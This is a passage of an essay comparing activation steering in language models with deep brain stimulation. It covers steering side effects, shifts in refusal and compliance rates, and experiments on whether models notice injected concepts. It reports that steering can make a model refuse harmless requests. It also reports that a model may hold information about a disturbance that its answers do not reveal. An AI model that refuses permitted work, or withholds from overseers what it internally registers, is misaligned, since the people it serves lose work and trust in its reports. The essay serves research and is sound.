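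In other cases, steering seems to have a threshold. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that later layers tend to pull a disturbed activation back towards the kinds that ordinary text produces. They describe these kinds of activation as basins, and argue that steering works by moving an activation from one basin into another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing a single token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. When they steered a model from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each activation worked better than a fixed strength. Doctors also adjust stimulation for each patient, but they have to judge the result from symptoms.

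### Side effects

Very strong steering can make a model incoherent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this "brain damage". When Lindsey added a strong vector for "vegetables" to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me" as if it were a person. At higher strengths, the models he tested often produced garbled text. When Tang and colleagues subtracted a hallucination vector at a strength of 3, one model's coherence score fell to 40%, though the score stayed above 89% in their other five tests.

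Too much brain stimulation can be harder to recognise than too much steering, because the person may only seem unusually confident, while the model writes nonsense about vegetables. The man who planned a swimming pool on top of his flat was manic, but he could still make plans and buy things.

Steering can also have side effects that are hard to notice. Tang and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests. In one model, the rate fell from 72.3% to 4.4% as they raised the strength of the hallucination vector during training. Hallucination, which they were trying to suppress, stayed at 70% or above in every model. The training data had probably weakened the models' refusals, and the vector may have partly undone this. This side effect was welcome, but a flattery vector raised the rate in one model from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run.

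The coherence and MMLU scores would not have shown these changes, just as a neurologist who measured only tremor and memory would miss a patient's gambling.

### What each method acts on

A surgeon chooses where to put the electrode, and the current affects whatever fibres are nearby. A steering vector is instead a pattern spread over all the numbers at a layer, so researchers can use the same layer to push a model towards refusal, flattery or talk of weddings by changing the pattern.

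In the language model, the same layers that carry refusal also carry facts, languages and ordinary concepts such as bread, so a method can target one goal even if the system has no separate place for goals. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a separate store of goals in the brain if an electrode at one site could do the same. The hallucination vector's effect on refusal also suggests that the patterns aren't fully independent, even if they are distinct enough for researchers to steer them separately.

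### Whether the model notices

Lindsey tested whether models can report when someone has added a vector to their activations. He told each model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The vectors stood for words such as "dust" or "poetry". To pass, a model had to report an injected thought before it mentioned the word, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text.

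Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and the standard models Lindsey tested made no false reports in 100 trials without a vector. The vectors didn't make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply biasing it toward that answer. In one failed trial with a vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked if it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection, only two of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the vector.

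*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in models with public weights, again at modest rates and without false reports on the standard prompt. In Gemma3-27B, some internal features respond to a disturbance and switch off others that would produce the answer "no". The ability appeared only after training that compared better answers with worse ones. At one steering strength, removing the direction associated with refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model therefore seems to have contained information about the disturbance that didn't appear in its answers.

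Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the case of a patient who takes a stimulated motive for his own. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also injected a "bread" vector into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Meier and D'Sa have a similar worry about the reasons patients give under DBS.

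These experiments set a stricter standard for insight than most studies of patients do. A man who sees that his savings are gone and realises he has changed has insight, but he has inferred the change from what he did, and Lindsey's test excludes such inferences. The test is also narrower, since it mostly used single words. A model that detects "bread" might not detect a vector that makes it more impatient or more willing to flatter.

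### Where the comparison breaks down

None of this work shows that a steered model feels anything, so it may have no urges. Lindsey explicitly leaves open whether models have subjective experience. Even a model that feels nothing might care in the broad sense if it pursues a goal over many steps. But in most of these experiments the model only answered a question or wrote a short text, and it gave up nothing by choosing one answer over another. Parvizi's patients didn't have to persist at anything either when they reported determination, but we have good reason to think they felt something.

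Language models also acquire their tendencies differently from people. Luc is drawn to the casino because he has won there. A language model learns mainly by predicting text that people wrote, then from further training on which answers people prefer. It can learn how a gambler or a psychopath talks without having won a bet or hurt anyone.

This may explain why steering seems able to supply a goal on demand when drugs and electrodes can't. In Luc's case, dopamine could only amplify what he had already learned. The huge amount of text used to train a model probably includes most of the goals that people write about, so the vector usually has something to strengthen. Bigelow and colleagues similarly suggest that no amount of steering will work if a model doesn't represent a concept at all.

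Researchers compute a steering vector from examples of the behaviour they want, so it isn't very surprising that it tends to produce that behaviour. An electrode lacks this advantage and is more like a vector chosen without knowing what it represents. To steer a person the way a vector steers a model, researchers would have to record from a very large number of brain cells while the person did and didn't want something, and then reproduce the difference in those same cells.

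### Lessons in each direction

Researchers who steer models could borrow several practices from the better clinical studies. They could use a random vector of the same size as a sham treatment, to check that an effect depends on what the vector represents and not just on disturbing the model. Lindsey did this in his detection experiments, and the model found random vectors harder to detect than vectors representing concepts. Researchers could also look for changes well outside the target behaviour, as doctors now ask patients about shopping and sex as well as tremor. Above all, they should test the model's grasp of the specific facts behind its choice, because general tests such as MMLU are as insensitive as the short cognitive tests that many patients with impulse control disorders pass.

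The work on language models also suggests an experiment on patients. If a dopamine drug adds to the pull of gambling the way steering adds to the odds of a model's behavior, a patient on a higher dose should need fewer reminders of gambling before he wants to play. Researchers could vary the number of reminders, with patients on and off the drug, and see whether the drug changes how many it takes to produce the urge. They should also ask patients each time to estimate their chances of winning and their expected losses, to rule out a change in belief. The results on language models are a reason to try this, but they aren't evidence of what patients would do.
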